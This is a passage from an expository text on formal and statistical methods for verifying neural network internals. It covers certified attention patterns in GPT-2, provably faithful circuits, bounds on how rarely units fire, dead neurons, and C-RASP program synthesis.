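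As in the example with $a$ and $b$, it helps to keep track of how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose an attention head's three weights are in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. From the ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But attention weights add up to 1, and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets more weight than the second.

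Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that seem to detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice, allowing every number in the tokens' embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that the token the head attends to most stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. Even on the original sentences, the second head showed the expected pattern in only 36 cases, compared with 60 for the first.

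These guarantees cover very small changes. The researchers estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The permitted range therefore contains no other real sentence, and the proof doesn't show that the head looks for repeated words in other texts. For a smaller model, BERT-tiny, the researchers also used ranges built from five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what we usually want to know. They could prove less about these ranges, certifying at most 57% of cases for either head.

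The results for the first layer are proofs, but those for deeper layers depend on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. The method also becomes less effective as models grow. In GPT-2 medium, it certified 41% of cases, although a search found no counterexamples in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

### Circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits that provably reproduce a network's output over a range of inputs. They give the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a given tolerance. A successful proof in effect shows that a unit measuring how far the difference exceeds the tolerance never activates.

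They find a circuit by the common method of removing components one at a time, but remove a component only if the verifier can prove that the rest still works. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a test on sample inputs instead of a proof. The networks were small image classifiers and similar vision models, and the inputs were specific images with slightly changed pixels. The last column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance over the whole range.

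| Data set | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, proof | Sampled circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

Sampling took less than a second on average. All the circuits with proofs held, because the procedure accepts only circuits that do. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so most of the sampled circuits seem to have left out a few components that matter for nearby inputs.

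A second guarantee covers the fixed values given to components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these to zero or to an average, which is somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works with any values the removed components could take over a range of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages met this condition.

They also study what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In one example, a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ combines six components with XOR. The first five are $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, and so do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the output is $x_2$.

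The first three components form a working circuit that fails if we remove any one of them. But if we remove both copies of $x_1$ together, it works again, so checking one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues show that certain combinations of their first two guarantees have this property, so for those combinations, checking one component at a time finds a circuit with no unnecessary components.

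Even such a circuit may not be unique, as with the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. In the example, the first component works on its own, but so do the second and fourth together, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither circuit has unnecessary parts, and we can prove both correct for every input.

### What silence on a sample shows

For models that are too large for these methods, we can still use statistics. Suppose a unit stays silent on $n$ inputs, chosen independently from some source. If it fires on a share $p$ of the inputs from that source, the chance of this is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

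$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the unit is silent on a million inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that it fires on fewer than about 3 in a million. We don't need to know the weights, and the method works for a model of any size.

The guaranteed limit on how often a unit activates never reaches zero. At a rate of 3 in a million, a unit would activate 3,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion inputs a day. Even a low rate can matter if the unit is meant to detect a rare feature. Suppose one text in a million mentions an obscure breed of dog, and a unit activates on all of these texts. If it also activates on 3 in a million of the others, about three quarters of its activations are wrong.

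The inputs must also be independent. A million tokens from a thousand documents are not a million independent inputs, because tokens from the same document have a lot in common. The result applies only to inputs from the same source, so we can't use it to infer how often the unit fires on texts in another language or on prompts designed to activate it.

If we test many units, some of the limits will probably be wrong. With 100,000 silent units, a 5% chance of error for each could mean thousands of errors. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, we can divide each unit's 5% chance of error by 100,000. The limit then rises from 3 to about 14.5 in a million, and bringing it back down to 3 in a million takes almost five times as many inputs.

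### Dead neurons

Researchers often call a neuron dead if it never activates on the data they tried. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call a neuron inactive if its output is zero on the entire training set, and dead if it stays inactive during training. For activation functions that rarely give exactly zero, they treat an output as zero if its absolute value is below a small threshold, such as 0.01.

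Dead neurons are common because training adjusts a neuron's weights only when the neuron affects the network's output. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data gets no such adjustments, so it usually stays dead. It can recover if earlier layers change, but Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that few neurons did. Their method causes more neurons to die and removes them during training, which makes the network smaller and faster.

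For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether a dead neuron could fire on some unusual input. But the fact that it never fired on the training set doesn't prove that it can't. Even the statistical limit doesn't strictly apply, because training fitted the weights to the training inputs, so we need fresh data to use it.

Serra and colleagues found that about 32% of neurons in their MNIST classifiers looked stable on the training images. Only about 1% of these were unstable on the test images, so the training images were a good guide to similar images. But their exact method, which has to consider every possible image, found almost no stable neurons in networks trained without the penalty on weights.

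*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), by Voita and colleagues, reports that in some layers of a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of texts. According to the paper, these neurons may be unable to fire, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection.

For some neurons, a simple calculation could settle this (it is derived here and doesn't come from the paper). Many transformers normalise a list of $d$ numbers just before passing it to a layer of neurons, so that the squares of the numbers add up to at most $d$. The normalisation may also rescale and shift each number, but we can include this in the neuron's weights $w_1, \ldots, w_d$ and bias $\beta$. The neuron's total is then at most

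$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{w_1^2 + \cdots + w_d^2} + \beta$$

If this limit is 0 or less, the neuron can't fire on any text of any length. For example, if $d$ is 4 and the weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the first term is 2 × 2 = 4, so a bias of −5 makes the limit −1 and the neuron never fires. This check takes almost no time, even for a very large model. But it allows for every list of numbers with the right sum of squares, including lists that no text produces, so it will miss some neurons that can never fire. It also ignores rounding, which could matter if the limit is very close to 0.

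### Networks that are easier to check

How we build and train a network affects how much we can prove about it. The weight penalty that Serra and colleagues used creates stable neurons and often improved accuracy. Xie and Alanwar included their certificate when training some small models. For one type of model, this kept the certificates for endlessly repeated passages almost as good as those for the text alone. Accuracy for that type was over 80% in every run, but for Mamba it fell below 78% in two of three runs.

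We can also replace the network with a program. In the counting language C-RASP, each line has an exact meaning, so we don't have to guess what it represents. Jiang, Hague and colleagues verify C-RASP programs and also search for ones that fit a set of labelled texts. The search starts with a program and makes small random changes, such as replacing "and" with "or". It keeps a change that reduces errors or simplifies the program, and sometimes keeps one that makes the program worse, to avoid getting stuck.

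A program that fits the examples may still be wrong. For balanced brackets, the search found one that was correct on 99.5% of new examples. To get an exact program, the researchers combine the search with a model checker. In one version, they start with a correct program and search for a simpler one that does the same thing. The checker either proves that the two programs agree on texts of every length or finds a text on which they differ, and that text becomes a new example for the search. For balanced brackets, finding a program and proving it correct took 21 rounds and 70 seconds.

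This worked for 15 of 18 test problems within 300 seconds. In another version, the program had to fit a set of examples and also obey a general rule, and this worked for 11 of the 18. In the other cases, the search didn't find a correct program in time.

These programs come from examples, not from a trained transformer, so a proof about one of them doesn't establish anything about the units of an existing model. Dan Friedman and colleagues have trained transformers whose restricted design makes it possible to convert them into programs. Jiang and colleagues know of no restriction that does this for C-RASP, and existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for an idealised kind of transformer.
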